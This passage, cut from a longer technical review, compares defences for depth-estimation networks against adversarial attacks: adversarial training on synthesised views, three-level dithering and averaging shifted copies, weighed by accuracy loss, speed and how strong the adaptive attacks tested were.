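| Three-level dithering | RMSE 0.55 → 0.59 m (NYUv2) | One pass over the pixels | Adaptive attack with an approximate gradient |
| Averaging shifted copies | Not reported for depth | (2d + 1)² encoder runs per image | No adaptive attack |

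Training on synthesised views has the strongest evidence, because the researchers attacked each retrained network directly and in several ways. It also does not slow prediction. However, the tests used networks such as Monodepth2, which are much smaller than today's general-purpose estimators. Belousov and colleagues think adversarial training requires too much computation for large encoders, and it does not suit a frozen encoder that several tasks share.

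For a system that cannot retrain its encoder, three-level dithering offers the best balance in these results. It reduces clean accuracy by 0.04 m and adds very little time, and the worst attack so far raised the RMSE only to 0.96 m. The 0.96 m figure is the least certain of these results, since a better adaptive attack could raise it. Averaging shifted copies is slower and recovered less of the lost accuracy, although the two methods faced different attacks on different encoders. The slowdown may be smaller than one would expect from the number of copies. With a ResNet-50 classifier, 49 copies increased the time per image from 0.095 to 0.158 seconds, because the graphics card processed them in parallel.
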